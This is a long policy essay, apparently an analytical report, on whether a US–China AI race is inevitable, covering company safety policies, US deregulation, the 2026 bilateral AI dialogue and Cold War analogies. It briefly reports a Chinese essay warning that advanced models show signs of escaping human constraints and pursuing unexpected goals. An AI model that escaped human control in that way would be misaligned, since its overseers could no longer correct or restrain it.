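Chinese companies are more ambitious than these plans suggest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the eventual goal. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu also say they are pursuing AGI. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Alibaba seems to be an exception to jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

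The Chinese state is also spending heavily. In 2024 it set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry, and in early 2025 a fund of 60 billion yuan for AI. By comparison, four American companies spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 alone. The chip fund is also ambiguous evidence of a race to superintelligence, because China would want its own chips just as much if it were only replacing the best ones, which the United States has stopped selling it.

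China also has much less computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China, had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure each country's total computing power, but it suggests that China could not win a race that depended on computing power alone. It doesn't show whether China would like to win one. If a chip shortage is holding China back, its apparent restraint may end when Huawei can make enough chips.

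The shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind, either. Zhou (周, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, came fourth of 189 in one independent ranking. Zhou describes governments and companies everywhere as competing fiercely for a leading position in AI, and says that the gap between China and the United States keeps narrowing. Chinese writers therefore talk about a race too, but in Zhou's account it is a contest over better models, cheap electricity and industrial strength, and most of the leading Chinese models are free to download. Giving models away fits poorly with seeking lasting dominance, although a company that is behind may do it to win users.

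The evidence supports a fairly modest claim, that Chinese companies want AGI and Beijing wants them to keep up with the Americans. Beijing has not publicly committed to reaching superintelligence first, though it could have a secret programme. There is very little evidence on whether China would keep racing under limits that also bound the United States, because the two governments have never tried such limits.

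What Americans say about China's aims could also change them. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published a plan that began with a declaration of a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant pointed out that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it suggests how a belief that China is racing, even if false at first, could lead China to race.

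In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, writes that the arms race to AGI "now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy", and points to Huawei's efforts to rebuild the chip industry inside China. By Merton's definition, which requires the belief to be false at first, he is only partly right. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the belief in a general competition was true before American policy could have made it so. The narrower belief, that China is racing to a superintelligence that would let it dominate everyone else, fits the definition better, because it seems to have been false when Americans began to act on it.

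### "No agreement can hold"

Aschenbrenner thought an agreement could hold, but only once the race had a clear winner. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposed to offer China a deal when "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". China would then have no other option. It would accept American safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs.

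Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack before the United States had won. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. The plan also faces the commitment problem from before 1914, because China would be relying on a promise from a country that had become strong enough to break it. If Chinese leaders saw this coming, they would have good reason to race, or to sabotage the American project, while they still could. Both countries could more easily trust a deal that left each able to resume its work.

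Chinese suspicions in some ways mirror American ones. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned in 2026 that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's rise. In July Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control", but he also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". Thorbecke concludes that American negotiators need to convince China that AI safety is not "another name for holding China back", rather than that the risks are real. China's suspicion is understandable after years of export controls that the United States justified on national security grounds.

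On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It does not call for AI development to slow down.

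Qing Yuan expects no comprehensive agreement in the near future. Qing blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and argues that these have eroded trust between the great powers and stalled cooperation on military AI. But Qing also recommends rebuilding trust by starting with easier subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, which is not advice that someone who thought the race was inevitable would give. Cooperation on floods and epidemics would do little by itself about superintelligence, though, and it might build trust too slowly.

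An even more direct criticism of fatalism appeared in *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state-run magazine in English. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), by an outside contributor, argues that race narratives can become "performative", meaning they help create what they describe. If each side assumes that holding back will only let the other get ahead, both will speed up. Paraná thinks American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance already reinforce each other in this way, as in a security dilemma, and that regular talks about incidents and misuse could slow the process. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the Chinese government has its own reasons to publish it, since an American who accepted it might also want to loosen export controls.

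The actions of Chinese developers are a better guide to China's commitment to human control of AI than the statements of its officials. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of the ten leading developers had published safety test results with any model in the past year. Americans who doubt China's commitment can reasonably point to this, though weak domestic rules are not evidence that China would break a treaty.

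### Who gains from the race narrative

American fears of losing an AI race to China date mostly from 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI. Companies soon used the fear to seek government money and argue against limits on technology. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep pace. An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker account that Transformer repeats. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind China.

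*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, April 2026) traces how technology companies used the narrative to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which draws on that research and names several people who gained. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Palantir, which supplies AI to armies, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, was one of the 12 commissioners who recommended the Manhattan Project for AGI. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and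 data centres.

None of this proves that they were insincere. Aschenbrenner may have invested in what he already believed, as an honest forecaster would. Triolo also traces part of the narrative to people who were worried about safety and had nothing to sell. Researchers had proposed controlling advanced chips so that nobody could misuse powerful AI. In 2021 and 2022, he writes, the concern narrowed from misuse in general to China in particular, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted chip exports. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded some of the research centres behind this shift. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses, so it has supported both the narrative and its critics.

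Comparing companies with different interests is more informative than adding up their profits. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. Each company says that its policy, which also suits its business, would help America stay ahead. Commercial interest therefore seems to influence what people conclude from the race, even if it does not explain why they believe there is one.

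What people believe can also differ from what serves their interests, and Dario Amodei is an example. In 2017 he warned that an AI race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By 2025, as the head of Anthropic, he was what Triolo calls a staunch proponent of winning that race. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, provided that China did not catch up. Romoser and colleagues report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said they would support a coordinated slowdown.

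According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Amodei and chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the July 2026 appeal for tools to slow automated AI development. They would be unlikely to ask their government to help build these tools if they thought the race was unstoppable. Most leaders of the main American AI companies therefore don't believe the race is inevitable, or at least no longer sound as if they do. By late 2026 they were publicly more hopeful about slowing down than the White House was.

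Even these appeals may partly serve the companies' interests. Thorbecke suspects that the strongest pressure on American developers has come from one another, not China, so a coordinated slowdown would save each of them an enormous amount of money. They would also risk little by supporting a slowdown that the government had just said it did not want. Accepting a delay that lost them customers would be much better evidence of what they believe.

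## Whether the belief has weakened AI testing and limits

Since January 2025 the American government has repealed the main federal order on AI safety, tried to stop states from regulating AI and let companies decide whether officials review their new models. Officials have often defended these decisions by citing the race with China, but that could be a popular reason for something they wanted to do anyway. Beliefs about China mattered only if officials would otherwise have kept the safeguards.

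### Repealing Biden's order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest AI systems to report their plans and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. Abiri cites the replacement as an example of treating safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership".

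The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, on the grounds that Biden's order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. That passage did not mention China. On the same day as the repeal, Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders, most of which had nothing to do with AI. A week later, Sacks complained that Biden had not asked whether China would accept the same burdens. He may well have thought so earlier, but Trump would probably have repealed the order even if China had posed no challenge in AI.

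The repeal weakened testing because it ended the legal duty to report results. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let government scientists examine new models, but that arrangement was voluntary.

### The Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The race was much more prominent in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". In it, the White House told agencies to look for rules that hold back AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money. But it also asked a government testing centre to examine the most advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and called for research on how to understand and control AI.

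Someone convinced that China will race could still want tests at home that barely slow companies down, so the plan is roughly what such a person might write. An administration that dislikes regulation but has no objection to research would probably write a similar plan. The two explanations differ over rules that barely slow companies down, because officials would have a reason to oppose those rules only if they disliked regulation.

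The fight over state AI laws helps separate fear of losing to China from dislike of regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large tax and spending bill. Abiri notes that supporters warned America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. But the ban would have blocked most laws written specifically for AI, including ones on faked images of real people and on software that screens job applicants. Those laws hardly affect how fast a company can train its next model. Some supporters may have sincerely feared that fifty sets of rules would add up to a serious delay, but the breadth of the ban suggests that dislike of regulation mattered more.

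The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters gave up once a compromise collapsed. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban and chaired a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", voted to remove it. Still, the Senate would not pass the ban, even though its members had heard the race argument and many of them wanted to beat China.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Meanwhile, California and New York adopted laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both states added these safeguards even though they are home to many of the companies and investors who would gain from an American victory.

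### Testing models before release

In June 2026 Trump left government review of new models voluntary, but that same month the White House briefly banned two Anthropic models over their cybersecurity safeguards. A ban hurts a company far more than a test does. A government that thought it could not accept any delay would be unlikely to have taken two of its country's leading models out of use.

The two decisions probably differ more because of the kind of danger involved than because of China. In the Anthropic case, officials thought they saw a specific threat, whereas a general duty to test would guard against dangers that nobody has found yet, some of which Trump has said "won't happen".

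In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the clearest case of a president citing the AI race as a reason to resist a safeguard. But he could want to stay ahead without holding any belief about what China would do under a shared rule, and his doubts about the danger would also have given him a reason to resist guardrails.

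In late November, companies' duties before release were still only a proposal. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US–China AI Dialogue Should Discuss Next"), suggested that the two governments discuss them next, and complained that an idea standing in the way had already become American policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected American and Chinese officials to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release. So at the start of December 2026, the United States was planning to discuss such tests with China while letting its own companies decline a federal review.

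| Decision | Reason officials gave | Likeliest other explanation | Evidence that beliefs about China changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Innovation and American dominance | A campaign promise; dislike of regulation | Weak: the party had promised it without mentioning China |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Winning the race | Dislike of regulation | Unclear: it favoured fewer rules but supported voluntary tests |
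| Attempts to override state laws, 2025 | Many sets of rules would help China win | Commercial interest; dislike of regulation | Weak: the ban covered many laws with little effect on speed |
| Reluctance to require tests or add guardrails, 2026 | Keeping America's lead | Doubt about the danger | Some: Trump cited the lead, but his government banned two models when it saw a threat |

### Company safeguards that depend on rivals

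In company safety policies, an expectation about rivals can lower safeguards more directly, because some developers promise less if others do not keep up.

OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to it. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, writing that its own adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on whether" organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

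Anthropic's policy became more permissive. In 2023 the company expected to loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if any other developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, and if this posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

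The reasoning behind such clauses is that protecting one's own model does little good once a rival's unprotected model is available. This is right for some dangers, because a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. But the reasoning is much weaker for the danger that a company loses control of its own system, because every unsafe system adds to that danger.

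Suppose safeguards cut the chance that a company's system causes a disaster from 5% to 1%, and a rival's system has a separate 5% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one disaster is about 6% with the safeguards and 9.75% without them. Dropping them adds 3.8 percentage points, almost as much as the 4 points it would add if the rival's system posed no risk. A company that applied the clause to every kind of danger would therefore make a serious mistake.

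The clauses also differ in whether a company must wait for its rival to act. OpenAI's clause requires a release that has already happened. Anthropic's 2024 clause could take effect on a forecast, and a company that expects the worst of its rivals will make that forecast more readily. If it then lowers its safeguards, a rival with a similar clause has a real event to respond to and may lower its own. The first company's forecast would then seem to have been right, which would make it a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage, but it still lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else.

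These clauses are not fatalistic in themselves, since a mutual limit also makes each side's restraint depend on the other's. A rival has less to gain by cutting corners if it knows that others will then do the same. A clause becomes a problem when the company using it has already decided that nobody else will hold back.

Anthropic came close to that position in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it did not make sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly finds that a state far ahead has less reason to race.

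Of these decisions, this one is the best evidence that expectations about rivals reduced restraint. Anthropic's leaders were still worried about AI, and they openly gave their competitors' conduct as a reason. But the company was also growing quickly and had much to lose by stopping, so commercial pressure could have produced the same decision. Its closest competitors were also American. The race it thought it could not stop alone was between companies, and would have existed without any prospect of war with China.

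ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei still announced his slowdown at Anthropic in September, after the change, and that Altman scaled back OpenAI's development the same month, writing that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". These announcements do not show how much either company slowed, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that American companies cannot slow down at all while China competes.

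### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has a name for the argument that countries must give up safety rules to win. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that moving a month faster always does more for a country's security than oversight could do by making AI less risky. He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing, and asks whether dropping the rules would help them compete. For that, three things would have to be true:

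- The lead that a country gains by going faster must last.
- Safety rules must slow development substantially.
- The extra speed must add more to the country's security than the lost safeguards take away.

Abiri rejects all of them. He answers the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These figures come from a website where users vote for the better of two answers, so they are a rough guide to military value at best, but they are good evidence that ordinary leads in AI are short.

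A supporter of racing could reply that a lead of a few months is enough if the first state to build superintelligence could stop everyone else from building it. Abiri's figures cannot settle that, because nobody has observed such a situation. But they weaken the case against an early pause, since a country that fell a few months behind could catch up just as China did. The narrow gap they show also makes trust more important, because in the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, beliefs about the other side matter most when two states are nearly level.

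On the second point, Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Most research on this concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that they generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is better evidence that good rules do little harm than that they speed companies up. But his argument would hold even if rules slowed companies slightly. A rule that slowed American development by 1% would set the country back less than four days a year, and one that slowed it by 10% would set it back about five weeks.

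His case against the third assumption is mostly a forecast. He expects weaker rules to leave people more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda in the near term, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. He may be right, but supporters and opponents of regulation disagree about how much a given rule would reduce each danger.

Abiri does show that companies and officials used the race to argue against regulation. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI told the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and in the same submission asked for relief from state laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted works. The copyright request, at least, had an obvious commercial motive, since an AI company saves money by not paying authors, regardless of what China does.

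He infers that the argument also shaped what governments did. This is less certain if, as he believes, the argument survives because it suits companies and politicians, who might find another if it lost its appeal. The Regulation Sacrifice also differs from fatalism because its supporters think America can win and then lock in its lead. They are optimistic about racing, even if many are pessimistic about China.

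### Safety standards during an arms race

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and their main concern is the use of AI by armies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers and officials think America must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China.
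2. They therefore accept more risk than safety engineers would normally allow.
3. Unreliable and insecure AI enters weapons and essential infrastructure.
4. Adversaries exploit its weaknesses, and America loses the advantage it was trying to protect.

This would meet Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy only if America had not already been losing its advantage. The argument is also about the fear of falling behind rather than the belief that conflict is inevitable, and that fear could come true even if China were not racing at all.

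Khlaaf and West compare today's AI companies with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed early methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr proposed a risk threshold, a level of danger above which somebody must act. He said a nuclear plant should never expose people to a risk of more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk they accept in ordinary life. He thought elected governments should make the final decision on such limits and engineers should only measure the risks. He held these views although he did not oppose the arms race. He had helped develop the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and thought Truman was right to use atomic weapons.

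Starr's example shows that someone can take an arms race seriously and still insist on strict safety standards. But the same governments were spreading fallout around the world with their weapons tests, so the example does not show that the nuclear race did not harm safety. During the Cold War, the public seems to have been better protected from reactors than from bombs. If AI follows that pattern, hospital AI might eventually have strict rules and military AI weak ones.

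Nobody has agreed on a threshold for AI. According to ABC News, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic warned in September 2026 of a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. That is about 1% a year for each person, a hundred times Starr's upper limit. Khlaaf and West would object to this comparison. They regard such forecasts as speculative and think talk of human extinction has helped companies replace established safety standards with their own.

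Khlaaf and West's comparison with older safety engineering shows how loosely AI developers use terms such as "safety case", which in other industries means a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. But the arms race is only one possible reason for the difference. Software has long had looser standards than nuclear reactors, and general-purpose AI is new enough that regulators are still working out what to measure. The claim that adversaries will exploit the results is a prediction, and they write only that lower standards "may" put the United States at a disadvantage.

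### The agreement in Washington

American and Chinese leaders negotiated about AI repeatedly in 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if they were convinced that no agreement could hold. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Biden's government had held one such meeting with China in Geneva in 2024. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington useful knowledge of China's progress and weaknesses. Even someone who expected nothing from an agreement might want to attend for that reason.

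On 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and at the end of the visit the two governments announced that they would:

- hold a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI
- set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The two official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ slightly. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. But the Chinese government still called it AI, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).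 The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name does not commit either government to discuss limits on systems far more capable than people.

Neither part of the agreement requires anyone to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Abiri observed in November that reporting an incident helps only after something has gone wrong.

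Someone certain that both countries will race could therefore have accepted everything in the Washington agreement. The agreement is evidence against the belief that the two governments can agree on nothing about AI, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a limit that slowed them down. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much for competition that bold joint action is very difficult.

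The Chinese side seems to have wanted more detail. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a state-linked social media account that had been wary of AI safety talks, was more hopeful after the summit. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China Should Discuss in November"), it proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to report one. These proposals may reflect official thinking, but they do not bind the Chinese government.

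### Whether the dialogue has met

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced that Chinese and US officials had held a first dialogue on AI during the September trade talks. That was before Trump and Xi formally established the new dialogue.

There is less evidence that the round due in November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The leaders did discuss AI there on 19 November, but five days later the Chinese magazine Caixin, which published Abiri's article, still described the next round as due that month. By early December neither government appears to have announced that it had happened. A short delay would mean little, but if the talks never resumed, people who think agreements with China are worthless would have a new example.

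### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump afterwards mentioned joint guardrails. Bessent gave the fullest public account of them the next day, when he described an understanding on military AI to CNBC.

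Bessent gave two versions of the understanding, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first was that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a general had ordered an attack, a drone that chose its own target during the battle would break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

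The narrower version would be easy to accept, because neither leader wants a machine to start a war without permission. Biden and Xi set a precedent for it in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The broader version would be a real restraint, since it could slow an army's weapons in battle, but it would be extremely hard to verify. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which suggests that he did not expect it to put America at much of a disadvantage.

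### Tighter chip controls

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. Analysts thought the new controls would test the US-China truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

Chip controls slow China without slowing America, so they are not mutual restraint. A government could use them even if it believed nothing would change China's intentions. They may also strengthen Chinese suspicions about American motives in the safety talks, making China less willing to accept limits.

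American chip policy is also less strict than one would expect if officials thought the AI race would decide the country's survival. China could still buy Nvidia's H200, its second tier of AI chip, with a licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own, and that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind". Someone who believes China is that far behind has less reason to fear that a few weeks of testing would lose the race.

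Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreement there to delay even one dangerous model until both sides had tested it would slow both sides somewhat. Nothing they announced in Washington or Shenzhen clearly does that.

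## How governments have dropped the belief, and what could weaken it in AI policy

The Soviet Union and China both taught for years that great wars were inevitable. The Soviet Union officially gave up the idea in 1956 and China in 1985, and each made large cuts to its army at about the same time. If the new doctrine caused the cuts, persuading officials that an AI race is avoidable could do a lot for safety, but persuasion alone will probably do little if leaders changed the doctrine to justify cuts they already wanted.

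### The Soviet Union

Lenin argued during the First World War that capitalist states would keep fighting each other over markets and colonies as long as capitalism lasted. In 1919 he added that collisions between Soviet Russia and the capitalist states were inevitable too.

The State Department's history slightly oversimplifies Stalin's view when it says he assumed that war with the West was inevitable. When *Pravda* asked whether a new world war was inevitable, Stalin (1951), in *When is War Not Inevitable?*, answered no, "At least at the present time". The next year, Stalin (1952), in *Inevitability of Wars among Capitalist Countries*, insisted that capitalist states would go on fighting each other and that a peace movement could only postpone particular wars.

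In March 1954 the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would destroy civilisation. His rivals, including Nikita Khrushchev, attacked him for it, because the party held that only capitalism would perish, and Malenkov took the remark back. Two years later Khrushchev, by then the dominant leader, told the Twentieth Party Congress that war was not "fatalistically inevitable". He said that Lenin's view that war was inevitable had been "absolutely correct" for its time, but that the socialist countries, the neutral states and the peace movement had since become strong enough to prevent a war if they made the effort.

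The troop cuts began before this speech. The Soviet government announced a cut of 640,000 men in August 1955 and another of 1.2 million in May 1956. A further cut of 300,000 in January 1958 brought the total to nearly two million, according to the History Channel's *This Day In History*. An article on RallyPoint also gives economic motives for the cuts, since the money could go to industry, which was short of workers.

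In a December memo, Khrushchev (1959) proposed cutting another 1 to 1.5 million men from the Soviet armed forces, even if no other country did the same. He argued that missiles and hydrogen bombs now protected the country, so a huge army only held back the economy. His restraint on troop numbers therefore depended on a nuclear build-up. By Western estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 400 warheads in 1956 to about 5,000 in 1964.

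Craig and Radchenko (2017), in *MAD, not Marx*, credit the nuclear revolution rather than ideology for Khrushchev's outlook, and the order of events supports them. Khrushchev told an Egyptian journalist that he could not sleep for several days after learning what nuclear weapons could do. But the doctrine probably had some effect too. Malenkov's retreat shows that a Soviet official took a risk by saying that nobody could win a world war. After 1956, officials could argue for limits without contradicting the party, and in his 1956 speech Khrushchev offered to stop hydrogen bomb tests without waiting for a broader agreement.

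Washington was not reassured. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary nine months after the speech, and the 1958 cut had little effect on American policy, according to RallyPoint's article. In July 1961 Khrushchev suspended the latest round of cuts, blaming the Western build-up over Berlin, as Real Time 1960s recounts. He also raised military spending by about a third. The Berlin crisis was enough to restart the Soviet build-up, even though Khrushchev still did not believe war was inevitable.

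### China

Mao Zedong rejected Khrushchev's revision. From the mid-1960s he told China to prepare for a large nuclear war that would come early. At first he mostly feared the United States, which was escalating the war in Vietnam. After border clashes in 1969 he mostly feared the Soviet Union, and he had some reason to, because that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

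Mao's government moved much of China's heavy industry inland under a programme called the Third Front. The programme cost about 205 billion yuan between 1964 and 1980, roughly two fifths of all state investment in construction. Many of the new factories were far from their suppliers and customers. Deng (1985), in *Speech At An Enlarged Meeting of the Military Commission*, said that China had put factories in mountains and caves because its leaders thought war was "inevitable and imminent". This is some of the best evidence that a belief in inevitable war can change policy on a huge scale, although the policy dispersed industry and did not involve giving up weapons.

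Deng Xiaoping, by then China's paramount leader, told the same meeting that this view had changed. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could start a world war, he argued, and neither dared to. He thought it possible that there would be no large war "for a fairly long time to come", but warned that the superpowers' arms race was still dangerous.

He also confirmed a cut of one million troops, from about 4.2 million. But according to Wikiwand's *Reduction of One Million Troops*, he had proposed it the previous November, and China's official military budget had already fallen from 22.3 billion yuan in 1979 to 16.8 billion in 1981. Deng said the cut would be "all the more necessary" if the world situation got worse, because an overstaffed army would be hard to command in a war. So someone who still expected a war could have supported the cut.

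The CIA's *China* (1986) treats Deng's policy as part of a long effort to reform the army. An Indian military journal's *PLA in the Deng Era* stresses the weaker threat, saying that China's unusually safe surroundings allowed Deng to put the armed forces last among his priorities. Deng's own explanation was partly economic. He told the generals to "wait patiently for a few years" because he wanted to buy better weapons once China was richer. China has since carried out the build-up he postponed, and its nuclear arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 1985 to about 600 in 2025.

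China's entry into arms control followed a similar pattern. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, a year before the speech. In June 1985 it sent extracts from the speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva (United Nations, *Letter dated 85/06/25 addressed to the President of the Conference on Disarmament*, 1985). It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, two months after its last test. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and China wanted foreign trade and a better reputation, so the new doctrine can be only part of the explanation.

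In both the Soviet Union and China, practical reasons to drop the belief came first, and leaders revised the doctrine within a few years. Revising it probably helped the policy last, because officials could then plan for peace without seeming disloyal. For AI, this suggests that changing what officials stand to lose by holding back will do more than telling them to be hopeful. It also suggests how they could change their minds without embarrassment. Khrushchev and Deng could each say that the world had changed, so neither had to call his predecessors fools. An American official could likewise say that limits were impossible to check in 2023 and that better tools have since made checking possible.

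### Giving the odds

Asking for probabilities could weaken the belief that an AI race with China is inevitable. Instead of saying that China "will" race, people would estimate the odds of a race with and without an agreement on limits between the United States and China. Anyone who thinks the race is inevitable would have to argue that an agreement wouldn't change the odds at all.

In a study published in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested numerical forecasts on national security professionals. Those who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather information, than those who read vague phrases. This result is encouraging because the participants were closer to real decision-makers than the students and voters in most experiments on hope. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves,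 using numbers made their overconfidence worse. Asking for numbers might therefore not make an official who is sure of China's intentions any less certain.

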